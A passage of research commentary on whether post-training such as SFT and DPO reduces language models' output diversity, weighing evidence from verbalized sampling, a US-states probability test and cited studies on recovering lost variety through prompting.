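Verbalized sampling leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so any variety it reveals was still available after tuning. On the Tülu 3 poems, it gave a diversity score of about 30% after each stage of tuning, roughly two-thirds of the base model's 45.4%. With direct requests, the score after DPO was less than a quarter of the base model's. Tuning had made many answers unlikely in reply to a direct request without removing the model's ability to write them.

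DPO roughly halved the variety of direct answers but hardly affected the variety under verbalized sampling, so changing the prompt could avoid nearly all of that loss. The remaining gap of about 15 points was already there after SFT. SFT may have removed some answers more thoroughly, or the gap may consist largely of the base model's rambling, which would not be worth recovering.

A diversity score cannot show whether the recovered answers are the ones that tuning removed, because a model asked for a varied list may invent new ones. A test with American states comes closer to checking this. When asked directly to name a state, a model mostly chose from a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, the average probabilities over ten trials were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text (a KL divergence of 0.12). This suggests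 that the model retained the original distribution well, at least for simple facts.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from Olmo 3 that changes made when a model is used cannot by themselves solve the loss of diversity. But their evidence comes from a test in which the Think models skipped their written reasoning, and this failed on most tasks. Skipping the reasoning changes the format of a reply but doesn't ask for alternatives, so other prompts might still work.

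The evidence better fits a weaker version of their claim, that prompts can recover a substantial part of the lost variety. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asking released models for several stories in one reply raised diversity, but not to the base models' level. The released models had up to 72 billion parameters, so small size doesn't explain the remaining gap. So far, only changes to training have come close to recovering all of the lost variety, and only in small models.
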